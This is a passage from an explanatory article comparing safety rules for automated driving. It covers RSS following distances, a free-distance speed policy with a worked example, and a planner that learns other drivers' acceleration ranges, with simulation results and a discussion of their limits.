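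A rule that relied on swerving would therefore need free space in the next lane at every moment. If every car used such a rule, keeping that space free would use up much of the road space saved by shorter following distances. The proof would also become harder, because RSS treats other cars one at a time, and a swerve away from one car may lead into the path of another.

Ruan and colleagues use their limit to decide which tests are fair. It would be a poor following rule because a controller that kept only this distance would have no margin for responding late or braking below the maximum.

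### Using all the free distance

Wang and colleagues ask how fast a car can drive if it must still always be able to stop. They point out that poor performance can be dangerous too, for example when a car takes too long to overtake. Their model uses only the free distance ahead, F, and two functions that give the distance the car needs to brake or accelerate from one speed to another.

The car is safe if it can stop within F and the obstacle ahead does not move towards it. If there is distance to spare, the car accelerates to the highest speed from which it could still stop in time, and then brakes. With constant acceleration a and braking b, a car that starts at speed V can reach

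v = √((2abF + bV²)/(a + b))

unless the speed limit is lower. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s with 100 metres free, and both rates are 2 m/s². It accelerates to 15.8 m/s over 37.5 metres and uses the other 62.5 to stop, which takes 10.8 seconds. If it held its speed and braked only at the end, it would take 12.5 seconds.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed obstacle, this policy is safe and efficient, meaning that a higher speed at any point would compromise safety. A real controller can't recalculate the best speed continuously, so theirs switches between fixed speed levels and uses distances calculated in advance. They prove that this version is also safe and that it becomes more efficient with more levels.

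In a driving simulator, the controller followed a car whose speed rose and fell between zero and 28 m/s every 20 seconds. The smallest gap was about 60 metres with two speed levels and 33 metres with eight, so the controller made better use of the road with eight. The speed curves for six and eight levels were almost identical, so adding more would have gained little.

In these tests, the controller treated the leader as if it could stop instantly. When Wang and colleagues added the leader's braking distance to the free distance, as RSS does, the smallest gap fell from 33 to 17 metres, but the car was no longer protected against a leader that crashes and stops instantly.

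The efficiency theorem covers only one car's travel time. A car that always accelerates as much as safety allows and then brakes may save a second or two while making the cars behind it change speed repeatedly. The theorem does not show that a road full of such cars would carry more vehicles.

### Learning how each driver behaves

Most drivers use only a small part of what their cars can do. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use this to shrink the reachable sets that make a cautious planner freeze. For each nearby car, their program records the accelerations it observes and finds the smallest ellipse that contains them. It then assumes that the car's accelerations will stay within that ellipse and calculates where the car could be over the next four seconds. If a later acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the program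 enlarges the ellipse.

A car that may accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² could be up to 24 metres ahead of or behind its expected position after four seconds. With a limit of 0.2 m/s², it could be at most 1.6 metres away. Yang and colleagues deliberately start with this lower limit, which is too low, and let the program correct it.

The automated car also makes two plans. The ordinary plan assumes that others will keep their speed, while the contingency plan avoids every position in the learned sets. Both begin with the same 0.4 seconds of driving, so the car can follow the faster plan and still be able to switch to the safer one.

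Yang and colleagues tested this in a scene from recorded US highway traffic in which another car cuts in, pauses and suddenly moves over again. They ran the scene three times at each of 11 starting gaps.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance to another car (metres) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others keep their speed | 27% | 0.31 | 19.9 |
| Learned sets, two plans | 0% | 1.48 | 19.3 |
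| Worst-case sets, two plans | 0% | 6.53 | 15.8 |
| Learned sets, one plan | 0% | 5.61 | 14.3 |

The planner with learned sets was 23% faster than the worst-case planner and did not collide more often. Over a run of about 12 seconds, the worst-case planner fell 42 metres behind, a delay of roughly two seconds. An earlier method, shown in the last row, learned in the same way but made only one plan. It was the slowest of all, so learning did not save time by itself.

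At a simulated junction without traffic lights, the worst-case planner waited for the whole crossing to clear. The learned-set planner drove through, passing within 0.55 metres of another vehicle.

Completing 33 runs of a single highway scene without a collision is weak evidence of safety. Even if the runs were independent, a planner that crashed in 5% of runs would have an 18% chance of completing all 33 without a crash. The worst-case planner was also less cautious than its name suggests, because it assumed that other vehicles would brake at no more than 3 m/s². The saving also depends on good sensors. When Yang and colleagues added measurement noise with occasional very large errors, their planner's average speed fell to 14.6 m/s.

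The theorems behind the method hold only while other drivers stay within their learned sets. During a manoeuvre of fixed length, no driver may do anything that enlarges a set. In normal driving, the time between two enlargements must be longer than the period the planner looks ahead.

Suppose a driver has held an almost constant speed of 30 m/s for several minutes. The learned set is small, so it would allow a car to follow 10 metres behind. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s² because an animal has run onto the road, the program detects the change almost immediately and enlarges the set. But if the follower starts braking at 6 m/s² half a second later, the cars collide after about two seconds, with the follower moving 7 m/s faster. The planner can fall back on the rest of its previous plan or make an emergency stop, but neither is certain to prevent the crash.

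In setting B, RSS allows for the same braking and requires a gap of 39 metres in advance. Emergency braking is rare, so it is unlikely to occur in a few minutes of ordinary driving, and the steadiest drivers get the smallest margins. Yang and colleagues note that engineers can include the worst case in the set from the start. But the program can only enlarge the set, not shrink it, so the car would then drive as slowly as it would under the worst-case planner.
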